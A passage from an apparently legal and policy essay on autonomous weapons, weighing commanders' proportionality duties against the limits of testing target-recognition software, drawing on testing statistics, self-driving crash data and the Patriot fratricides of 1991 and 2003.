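Schmitt and Thurnher believed when they wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, so they had no record of how such weapons fail. Most of their examples concern limits that someone could know about in advance, such as the inaccuracy of a Scud. A munition that everyone believes can recognise a carrier, but that sometimes cannot, is a harder case for them because the commander has no particular reason to keep it away from farms.

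### Expected mistakes

Wood considers a weapon that its user knows will shoot civilians by mistake. In his hypothetical case, an enemy command centre is next to an office building in a city. Between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, usually work in the command centre, which is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside and might harm people next door. Alternatively, the attacker can send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five of the civilians.

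A critic would say that the bomb kills people because they are near a target, while the drone picks out the secretary and shoots her. Wood answers that the drone does not make choices, so nobody makes a separate decision to attack the secretary. The commander makes the only decision, and she directs the drone at the command centre, as she would have directed the bomb. The deaths she expects are therefore incidental in both cases, and the proportionality rule governs them. Because the drone would kill fewer civilians, the duty to minimise harm obliges her to use it, unless she has an overriding military reason to save it for another mission.

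This is a strong argument about the command centre, and the outcome is hard to dislike, since several cleaners survive. But it depends on everyone the drone shoots being inside a military objective that the commander could lawfully have destroyed with all of them in it. The harvester driver is not inside anything the commander may destroy. She has directed her munitions at a dozen carriers somewhere in forty square kilometres, and the land itself is not a military objective. If any death that follows from a launch at real enemies counts as incidental, so does the harm from almost every mistake an autonomous weapon could make, and the ban on indiscriminate attacks would prohibit less.

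The drone's user also knows how many civilians it will probably shoot, roughly which ones, and why. Wood holds that a weapon must be predictable enough for a particular mission. Its user must ask what it does reliably, what it does badly, and whether it is likely to hit anything civilian, and if so, in which situations and why. A commander who could answer all of this would satisfy most of what the ICRC wants. Wood defends launching a weapon with serious faults that its user understands, which is different from launching one with faults that nobody has found. He does allow for some unpredictability, but holds that a less predictable system will have fewer permissible uses.

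### The comparison with human error

Heller, a law professor who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* by considering the mistakes soldiers make. He objects that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly, whereas real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. If they make more mistakes than the weapon would, he sees no sense in rejecting the weapon for making some.

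Part of his case is that distinction usually requires less human insight than critics suppose. Recognising a uniform, for example, means recognising an object. He quotes the American law professor Geoffrey Corn, who argued in a 2016 book chapter that soldiers may attack members of an enemy force because of the threat they presume the group to pose. They need not establish that each member is behaving dangerously, and the presumption applies to each member until that person is out of the fight. Corn's point means that the August commander does not have to judge the conduct of each carrier's crew. It does not help her with the harvester, because the presumption applies only to members of the enemy force, and the munition misidentified the harvester as part of that force.

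The evidence of human error is extensive. Heller cites the legal scholar Gregory McNeal's estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the researcher Larry Lewis's estimate that it caused about half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He also describes an experiment in which trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They thought too little about how reliable their sources were and gave more weight to evidence that supported their final conclusions. Experienced officers did hardly any better than trainees.

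In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made a similar mistake. They shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they believed it was descending to attack them. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the ship's computers had correctly indicated that it was climbing. The two writers also recall that in 1994 American fighter pilots destroyed two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq after flying past for a close look.

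These cases show that people in charge can still make terrible errors, but they show less about how any particular weapon compares. The share of civilian deaths that came from misidentification does not measure how often soldiers misidentify what they see, so it cannot be compared with how often the munition dives at the wrong target. Many of the fighters in Iraq and Afghanistan also dressed like civilians, while a human observer with a good view of the August fields might almost never confuse a harvester with a troop carrier. Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually follow the law better than soldiers, but he accepts that they will struggle with some cases for now.

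For the meantime, Heller proposes "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. People should choose a lawful target or class of targets, and make sure before the battle that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. They can do this slowly and with the relevant information, whereas anyone supervising the weapon in combat has to decide under stress. Schmitt and Thurnher place the decisive judgement with the commander at launch. Heller divides it between those who programme the weapon and those who activate it, so the battalion commander has less to judge that evening and relies more on people she may never meet. But certification in his account covers only a particular mission, so a finding that the munitions are better than soldiers at spotting carriers on open roads in spring would not certify them for use during a harvest.

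If an autonomous weapon is more accurate than the alternatives, refusing to use it can lead to more civilian deaths. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that a commander without such a weapon may still attack lawfully with her other weapons, as long as the harm is proportionate. Suppose the August commander gave up her munitions because she could not explain their software, and instead shelled the woods and farmyards where she thought the carriers were hiding. More farmers might die than if she had used the munitions.

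The same duty can also rule the autonomous weapon out. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that the commander may not use it if a readily available alternative would achieve the same military result with less civilian harm, without adding significant risk to its operator. She therefore has to compare the munitions with every feasible alternative, including a drone whose pilot chooses each target. Civilian harm is easier to estimate for artillery, because gunners have long experience of where shells fall. The estimate for the munitions may be lower, but it deserves less trust if it comes from trials on ground that looked nothing like the fields in front of her.

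### Harm from an unknown cause

Whether the August launch was proportionate depends partly on how the estimate of civilian harm accounts for undiscovered failures. Suppose the munition dived at the wrong object in 20 of 1,000 test dives, or 2 per cent, and the commander knows only the total. If all six of her munitions dive at something, she should expect 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 wrong strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent.

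There are good reasons to count this harm as "expected" even though she does not know what causes it. The text of the proportionality rule does not mention how the harm comes about. A gunner allows for shells that fall wide without knowing which ones will. The American method for estimating collateral damage, as Schmitt and Thurnher describe it, accounts for a weapon's precision, its blast and the probability that civilians are in nearby buildings. An error rate could readily be included too. A commander who left it out because nobody could explain the errors would be ignoring information she had.

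It makes more sense to weigh each possible harm by its probability than to count only the likeliest result, which at an 11 per cent chance of harm is that no farmer is hurt. Otherwise an army could make a hundred such launches, hit about twelve wrong objects, and still be said to have expected no harm from any of the launches. Weighed by probability, the expected harm from the August launch is small. A wrong object may have nobody in it, and even 0.12 deaths would hardly be excessive for breaking up an armoured company. If the commander had good reason to trust the figure, her launch would be proportionate even though the driver died.

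Lawyers who think a mistaken strike is not "incidental" harm would instead weigh the error rate under the rules on verification or indiscriminate attacks. The error rate and the evidence for it matter under either approach.

The same average can reflect very different dangers. The table shows three causes that could produce an average of one wrong dive in 50, and what each would mean for the six munitions in August.

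| Cause of the errors | Expected wrong strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults in single munitions | 0.12 | About 11% |
| A fault that misleads all six munitions on one evening in 50 | 0.12 | 2% |
| Harvesters in low sun: 25 test flights met one, and the munition dived at it in 20 of them | 4.8, if each munition meets a harvester before a carrier | Over 99% |

A shared fault leaves the expected number unchanged but concentrates the harm. On most evenings nothing goes wrong, and on a bad one the commander burns six farm vehicles. The harvester fault is far worse, because on an evening when harvesters are everywhere, the average understates the danger by a factor of forty. A launch that looked easily proportionate would probably kill several farmers, and one could fairly ask whether she was attacking the enemy company at all.

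Sorting the 20 errors in the testers' records by target would have shown that the munition had hit a harvester every time. If no test flight had met a harvester, sorting the errors would not have revealed the fault, and the average would not have covered harvesters, because test statistics apply only to conditions like those of the tests. A commander who had only the average might reasonably have expected 0.12 wrong strikes in either case. She could still be at fault if a reasonable person would have asked what the average left out.

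This limits Schmitt and Thurnher's defence of an attacker who expected five deaths and caused fifteen. The defence protects an attacker who made a sound estimate and was unlucky. If the August commander got her figure by applying an error rate measured on spring roads to a harvest, and the manual stated where the tests took place, she did not make a sound estimate.

### How much a commander has to ask

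The reasonable commander standard includes a duty to look for information. Schmitt and Thurnher take a strict view of the duty to verify targets. They say an attacker must use all the weapon's sensors that would make identification more reliable and, where feasible, may also have to send another aircraft to find the enemy before she launches. Asking whether anyone has flown the munitions around farm machinery demands less, since it takes a staff officer a few minutes and puts nobody in danger.

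If the answer had been no, she still would not have known that a low sun and a hot engine could fool the software, but she would have known that her error rate came from roads in spring and that nobody could say whether it would hold during a harvest. She could then have excluded the fields being worked from the area, or used another weapon. Wood mentions that some anti-tank weapons may mistake farming equipment for targets, so the general danger is known, even if this version is new.

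Defenders of the commander fairly object that after an accident, anyone can name the question she should have asked, and countless objects might confuse a camera. Blaming her for every omission would mean judging her by hindsight. To avoid this, we can judge her by the circumstances she faced. Harvesters were working on the land she had chosen, at the hour she had chosen, and they are large machines with hot engines, so she had reason to ask about them. If the munition had dived at a passing carnival float instead, nobody could reasonably blame her for not having asked about floats.

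They can also say that she was entitled to leave such matters to the specialists. Pilots trust their mechanics, and a battalion commander cannot repeat the work of a test range. This argument holds for what the specialists examined. But the legal review did not assess her particular attack, so she still has to find out which conditions the testers covered.

Urgency can reduce how much she has to find out. Schmitt and Thurnher think an attacker may accept more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than on a quiet one. If the carriers were twenty minutes from a town she had to defend, launching with an untested assumption about harvesters could be reasonable, as long as the harm she had grounds to expect was not excessive. If they were parked under trees and she had all night, the same launch would be much harder to justify.

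## How far failures can be foreseen before a launch

The ICRC's case against the August launch and Schmitt and Thurnher's defence of such launches both depend on what the commander could have known about her munitions by six o'clock. Most of that knowledge must come from testing. Tests can reveal many failures and set an upper limit on how often the remaining ones occur. But that limit applies only in conditions like those of the tests, and it takes thousands of trials to get it low enough for farmland full of civilian vehicles.

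### How failures escape testing

Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains why testing cannot reveal every failure of an autonomous system. The data the system collects while it works have to be complete, accurate, relevant and similar to the data its makers used in development and testing, and such data are hard to get in war. Holland Michel concludes that some failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. He calls them "known unknowns" because people know that the system will fail but not how.

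When UNIDIR (2021) launched the report, it quoted him as saying that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong if it covers every failure. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about the report, gives two examples. If tests reveal that a camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, but never did so in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt it until the shooting is over. Yet testers might well have foreseen this error too if they had asked what else in a building is warm.

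One common cause of such surprises is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and tested and those in which it is used. Training recognition software on labelled pictures adjusts its internal settings, often many millions of numbers, until its answers match the labels. The software may come to rely on any feature that separates the classes in those pictures, even if a person would look for something else. Suppose the carriers in the training pictures had hot engines and the farm machines had cold ones. Engine heat would separate the two perfectly, and software that relied on it would pass any test that used pictures from the same collection. It could then mistake a harvester that had been working all afternoon for a carrier, especially if a low sun left little else visible but a dark outline.

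Repeated testing in one environment can hide failures that would occur in others. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) imagine a weapon whose makers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it to do well there, it may do worse in the tropics, even though its training covered them. The example is hypothetical, but they point out that the underlying brittleness is well documented in academic and industrial AI.

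Poor or missing sensor data can cause failures too. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists incomplete, low-quality and false data among the most common problems. In the August fields, dust might hide the wide cutting bar at the front of a harvester, the feature that least resembles a carrier. The software would then have to score what remained, a hot box about as long as a carrier. Popular Science describes a 2020 presentation in which a sensor company's executive boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The demonstration video marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets.

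An enemy can also deliberately supply false data. Popular Science recalls an experiment in which researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked a little more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. In another, a paper label reading "iPod" made a recognition program classify an apple as an iPod. Deception makes test statistics less useful, because ordinary trials measure how often a weapon fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. An enemy who finds a paint pattern that defeats the munition can put it on all his carriers.

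Components that pass their own tests can still fail together. Suppose the munition's rangefinder gets no reading through the dust, and the software assumes a standard distance of 400 metres. If the harvester is closer than that, the software will overestimate its length, and a harvester too short to match the carrier profile will now match it. Separate tests of the camera and the rangefinder could find nothing wrong with either. A combination of causes also led Patriot batteries to shoot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

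Spazian and colleagues warn that such hidden interactions can create feedback loops, especially between several autonomous systems. If the six munitions shared their findings, a false match by one might lead the others to accept weaker evidence about the same harvester. Backup systems can reduce some of these risks, but they also make the weapon more complex.

Learning after activation can also create new failures. Suppose each munition stored its best matches as new examples of a carrier. If the first was a harvester, the next harvester would score higher, making the same error more likely. Testers would have to consider both the version in front of them and the many sequences of objects it might learn from. Even software that never changes can become less accurate as its surroundings change, for example when the enemy welds cages over its carriers or local farmers buy a new model of harvester.

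### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers present the munition with 300 civilian objects, one at a time, and it attacks none of them. The error rate here is the share of assessed civilian objects that the munition would wrongly strike, not a share of dives like the 2 per cent in the earlier example.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of completing n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For 300 trials, solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 0.99 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, here 3/300 or 1 per cent, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

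This bound is an upper limit. The munition's true error rate may be much lower, but 300 error-free trials are too few to show that. For several true error rates, the table gives the chance of an error-free record and the expected number of wrong strikes if the weapon then assesses 500 civilian objects.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 300 trials | Expected wrong strikes among 500 civilian objects |
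|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 10 |

A weapon that made no errors in testing could therefore still strike about five civilian objects in 500. The August munitions would strike a little fewer, because each can strike only once. If the six shared the 500 objects equally and met no carriers first, each would have a 57 per cent chance of diving at a civilian object, which gives an average of 3.4 wrong strikes per launch.

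To put an upper bound of 0.2 per cent on the error rate, or one wrong strike in 500, testers would need 1,500 trials without an error. If the munition made one error, they would need about 2,400, because the bound would then be roughly 4.7 divided by the number of trials.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Three hundred passes over the same ten tractors on one sunny afternoon may provide little more evidence than ten passes. The trials also have to involve civilian objects, since 300 successful dives at carriers provide no evidence of how the weapon treats harvesters. The result applies only to the software version and confidence threshold that the testers used. The confidence threshold is the score that a possible target must reach before the weapon treats it as a match.

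The bound also fails, even if the testers calculated it correctly, when the battlefield differs from the test range. Suppose the munition would strike four in five of the harvesters it meets in low sun, but no other civilian objects. If only one object in 500 on the range is a harvester in low sun, the munition has a 62 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials. Over the August fields, where perhaps one civilian object in ten is a harvester in low sun, it would strike 8 per cent of the civilian objects it assessed, eight times the bound.

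Testers could calculate a separate bound for each set of conditions, but the number of trials grows quickly. Ten kinds of civilian vehicle, four states of light and three kinds of weather make 120 combinations. At 300 trials without a failure for each, they would need 36,000 trials, and they would still have no results for any condition they had left off the list.

### Tests of target recognition

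Researchers have measured how much the accuracy of recognition software changes from one setting to another, though mostly with general-purpose models and not with weapons. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used an image model that they had not trained for the task to sort 289 pictures of vehicles by function, such as armoured personnel carrier, military truck or self-propelled artillery. The pictures came from three public videos from Ukraine. The model was right about 81 per cent of the pictures from one video, 88 per cent from another and 45 per cent from the third. The researchers link the differences to the quality of the videos. A tester who had only the first two videos would have expected the model to be right more than 80 per cent of the time, and would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the third.

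This shows how far one model's accuracy can vary within a single war. It does not provide an error rate for any weapon, because a weapon's makers would presumably train its software for the job. Some of the mistakes may also have been legally harmless, such as taking an enemy howitzer for an enemy truck. Because frames from the same video resemble one another, the 289 pictures provide much less evidence than 289 independent trials would.

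*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which ran eight families of detection software on 3,316 frames that a European defence project had filmed in France and Norway. No public model could have been trained on this footage. The software had been trained on civilian pictures, and its only task was to draw a box around each person and vehicle. The best version scored 29.3 per cent on average precision, a measure that falls when a detector misses objects, raises false alarms or draws its boxes badly. For small objects seen from the air, no version scored above 10 per cent on a stricter form of the measure.

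Those scores understate how well the software would work in some practical uses. The researchers acknowledge that a detector could lose marks for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box, even though it had found the tank. The test also put tanks and civilian cars into one "vehicle" class, so it did not measure whether the software could tell them apart. Still, the results show that good performance on civilian pictures is poor evidence of good performance on military ones, and the researchers conclude that developers still need to train on military footage.

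More training can make software better in one setting and worse in another. Liezenga and colleagues retrained the detectors on drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs. The best overall detector's score rose from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent on aerial frames but fell from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent on frames taken from the ground.

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, found a similar trade-off with simulated snow. They collected about 50 pictures of each of 18 types of military vehicle and simulated snow by covering the test pictures with increasing numbers of small grey dots. Retraining the last stage of one model raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. But its robustness score, which is its average accuracy across all levels of snow divided by its accuracy on clear pictures, fell from 54.0 to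 36.0 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy under snow of about 30 per cent before retraining and 32 per cent after. A tester who used only clear pictures would have measured a gain of 32 percentage points, while the average gain under snow was about two.

The experiment is limited because grey dots are a crude imitation of snow and the researchers ran each evaluation only once. Retraining the whole model also preserved more of its robustness than retraining only the last stage. But the result still gives developers a good reason to repeat old tests after fixing a new failure. If engineers trained the August munitions to recognise harvesters, they would have to check that the munitions had not become worse at recognising other things, such as buses in fog.

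Developers cannot rely on larger models to stay accurate in unfamiliar conditions. Van Woerden and colleagues found that larger models performed better on obscured vehicles. But in *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of software that looks for landmines on the ground, larger models did not consistently keep more of their accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. The ranking of the best detectors also changed between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. An army that chose software by its score on a single test range might therefore buy the wrong product.

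### Failures of self-driving cars

Unlike target-recognition software, self-driving cars have a public record of failures in everyday use. The American road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes on public roads while some form of automation is engaged. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, the engineer Cummings (2026) uses these reports to consider how AI might fail in weapons. Heller takes the idea of meaningful human certification from her. The table gives her breakdown of the 2023 crashes in California.

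| Cause of crash | Share of crashes | Did developers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there | 50% | No |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection | 10% | Yes |
| Bad plan, despite correct sensing | 7% | Yes |

By her account, developers had anticipated the causes of only 17 per cent of the crashes. The other causes emerged after the cars were on real roads. She suggests that shadows and low sun may contribute to the false detections, but nobody knows for certain what causes them.

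In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car made by Cruise. The Cruise car braked and hit her. It had no sensors that could detect a person underneath it, and it then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Braking hard and pulling over after a collision are both sensible things for a car to do, but in this sequence of events pulling over was the wrong response.

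The evidence for false detections is weaker than it appears in the table. Cummings infers them from crashes in which another vehicle hit a braking self-driving car from behind. She compares the 50 per cent with about 30 per cent for human drivers, but a self-driving car might also brake too cautiously for something real. She also notes that researchers had long known such cars could detect obstacles that did not exist. Developers may therefore have known about the failure in general without expecting it to cause so many crashes.

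Her figures show that a well-funded industry, after years of development, missed the causes of most of its later crashes. Because they are shares of crashes and not crash rates, they cannot show how often the cars fail or whether the cars are safer than human drivers. None of the figures can be applied to a loitering munition. A weapon may do better than a car if its task is much narrower, such as hitting radars at sea. A weapon that searches for vehicles across farmland has many of the same problems as a car and must also deal with an enemy.

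### Drones in Ukraine and American trials

The most relevant evidence would come from autonomous drones in combat, but Cummings points out that militaries do not openly share the performance problems of their AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list several weapons with AI-related capabilities as deployed, including Russia's Lancet loitering munition and Ukraine's Saker Scout quadcopter. They say the Lancet is widely used in Ukraine and can reportedly choose targets autonomously. This establishes at most that such weapons are in use, not how often the Lancet strikes without a person choosing the target or how often it strikes the wrong thing.

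Strike videos cannot fill the gap, because a unit has little reason to publish footage of its drone hitting a tractor. Even an accurate hit rate would be of limited use, because a drone that loses its target and crashes in an empty field counts as a miss but harms nobody. To estimate the danger to the harvester driver, analysts would need to know how many civilian objects the drones assessed while choosing their own targets, how many they attacked, and under what conditions, but in a war zone the side that launched a drone may never find out what it hit.

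American trials could be easier to study, because testers control the range and can record every object that a weapon assesses. For years, the public learned how major American weapons did in testing mainly from the annual report of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees realistic trials. Members of Congress complained in a letter, released in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), that all the unclassified reports had disappeared from the Director's website by 31 July. The findings may still exist inside the Pentagon, but outsiders can no longer use that website to check whether a trial included anything like a harvest.

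### Limits on testing

Even well-funded testing leaves gaps. Testers cannot put real civilians on a live-fire range, and they do not know where the next war will be. Simulation is cheaper and safer, but it covers only what its programmers thought to include. Cummings considers physical trials essential because the worst surprises with self-driving cars appeared on real roads. She urges countries to invest in AI test ranges, which are expensive, and suggests that partnerships with private companies could help pay for them.

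Useful data are also scarce. Military footage is difficult to obtain, and an army that buys a model may not know which pictures the seller trained it on. According to Alblas and colleagues, engineers still inspect a model's wrong answers by hand to find what they have in common. The researchers tried to speed this up with software that grouped pictures by their surroundings and a second AI model that described each group. The method picked out disturbances they had deliberately added to pictures of dogs. On military pictures, however, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the method was not ready to run without people. It can also only sort failures that occur in the test pictures.

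In the United States, fewer people now oversee weapons testing. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, after weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed their tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by saying that redundant and non-essential work was slowing the delivery of weapons.

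The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The letter from members of Congress gives a starting figure of 126. The testing office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, although GAO says that several factors contributed to the decision to oversee fewer.

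According to the letter, GAO found that the cuts increased the risk of delivering weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They also lost access to a central collection of test data for about two months. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for developing weapons.

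Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* thought the cuts could speed up weapons delivery but risked removing independent oversight. Both effects are hard to measure for autonomous weapons, because GAO's table does not separate them from ships, aircraft and other programmes, and a programme that leaves the office's list may still be tested elsewhere in the military. But an independent official is well placed to ask whether a weapon's trials included farm machinery, and the office now has fewer people to do so.

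### Evidence that would be enough

An army cannot show that failures are rare enough until someone decides what rate is acceptable. That rate should be set per civilian object, and before the trials begin so that nobody can fit it to the results. It will depend on the mission. A rate of 0.2 per cent, or about one wrong match in 500 civilian objects, might be tolerable when the target is an armoured company about to attack a town, but not when it is a single parked truck.

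The trials then have to resemble the intended use. For the August launch, the testers would need to fly the final version of the software over working farms at harvest time, including in the evening, and record each civilian object the software assessed. They would also need to sort the results by object, light and weather.

Testers can estimate how likely the next trial is to reveal a new kind of failure. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Testers count the kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once and divide by the number of trials. Suppose that 3,000 independent trials produced nine kinds of failure, six of them once each. The chance that the next trial will produce a new kind is then about 6/3,000, or 0.2 per cent. If testers keep finding new kinds at that rate, their search is incomplete. Like the zero-failure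 bound, the estimate covers only conditions similar to those of the trials.

A harder test is to take the weapon somewhere its makers have never tried it. Before the trials, the makers should state how often they expect it to fail there. If their predictions hold at several unfamiliar sites, the army has some reason to trust their prediction for the next one. A separate team should also try to make the weapon fail by using paint, decoys and false signals, and the army should reward that team for finding failures. Once the weapon is in service, units need to report near misses as well as wrong strikes, and the makers need to repeat the relevant trials after each software change.

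The number of trials needed depends on how widely the army wants to use the weapon. A missile that attacks only warships in a closed stretch of sea might need relatively few, because few civilian objects there could trigger it. Munitions that search for carriers over farmland in every season could need tens of thousands. An army that cannot run that many could test the munitions thoroughly in winter or on open steppe, and approve them only for the conditions tested.

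## What commanders are told about known failures

Suppose testers had flown the munitions over working farms the previous autumn and found the harvester fault. By August it would have been a known failure, but knowing about it would have helped the commander only if someone had told her. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that control over an autonomous system depends partly on predicting how it will behave, including the conditions in which it will fail. An operator who knows those conditions can keep the system away from them. The commander could not learn them by inspecting a munition. The information had to come from engineers and testers, through offices that each had reasons to pass on less than they received.

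### From the engineers to the operator

The table follows the harvester fault along one possible route. The example is hypothetical, and armies divide this work in different ways.

| Who has the information | What they pass on | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's engineers | The munition sometimes attacks farm machines | The log of each case, which the company treats as a trade secret |
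| Testers | 20 wrong dives in 1,000 | All 20 were at harvesters |
| Legal reviewers | The weapon is lawful against armoured vehicles | The conditions they had in mind |
| Procurement office | The munition meets the required 98 per cent | Where the trials took place |
| Headquarters | Units may use it against armoured vehicles | Which software version the trials covered |
| Commander | The area, the hours and the target | Any reason to worry about farms |
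| Operator | Nothing further | What a false match looks like on the video feed |

Nobody on this route has to lie. The procurement office needs to know whether the munition meets the contract, and 98 per cent does.

A weapon can also inherit software that was safe in an older weapon only under conditions that no longer hold. Patriot, an American system that shoots at aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked on such systems for more than 35 years, recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the rules for the automatic mode had come from. The engineer said his colleagues had adapted them from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A military might accept a high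 risk of false alarms in a nuclear war, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley thinks the Army never fully grasped how much that changed the risk.

Armies have good reason to keep a weapon's failures secret, because an enemy could exploit them, but secrecy can also keep friendly units from learning about them. In 2005, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, left the details of recent Patriot missile tests to a classified report. A battery commander could perhaps have read it if she had the right clearance and knew it existed.

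After a software update, a warning may describe a version that the unit no longer uses. One Patriot update entered a limited user test in May 2012. According to DOT&E, the test ended only in January 2013, after a second round of regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. If the August munitions ran version 4.2 and the warning described 4.0, the commander could not tell whether the fault was still there.

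Sometimes a warning is too vague to use. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 people. Congressional auditors, in a 1992 report quoted by an article in the AI Incident Database, traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack. Four days before the attack, the Patriot project office had warned users about "very long run times" but had not told them how long that was. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and restarting its computer would have reset the clock.

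### The shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a board of inquiry's findings on its loss. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot air defence system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should reply automatically with a code, but no reply came. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

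The crew had followed their rules of engagement. They decided to fire, so the attack was not autonomous, but they relied on the software's classification of the target. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The left column below lists causes the board found, and the right column gives an inference about who could have known of each before that night.

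| Cause | Who was in a position to know |
|---|---|
| The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq was likely to have | The people who programmed them |
| Crews had trained on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms | The people who ran the training |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | The battery and its headquarters |
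| The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used | The battery and its headquarters |
| The planners who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were | The planners |
| The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display | Apparently nobody |

The aircrew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed. The Patriot crew also lacked information. They could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, notes that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft's IFF was working. If the crew had known this, they would have been more likely to override the software. The board thought that waiting would also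 have helped, because the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Hawley writes that units then left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. When radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, the tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile homed in on an American F-18 and killed the pilot.

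The order to make the launchers ready therefore activated them. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Earlier warnings about Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, also examined the shootdowns and found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had "performed very poorly" in the war. The committee was not very surprised, because many training exercises had shown the same thing, but it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. With some 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare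 failure could kill someone.

The committee accepted that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. Crews had learned to trust the system for such attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile that Patriot engaged.

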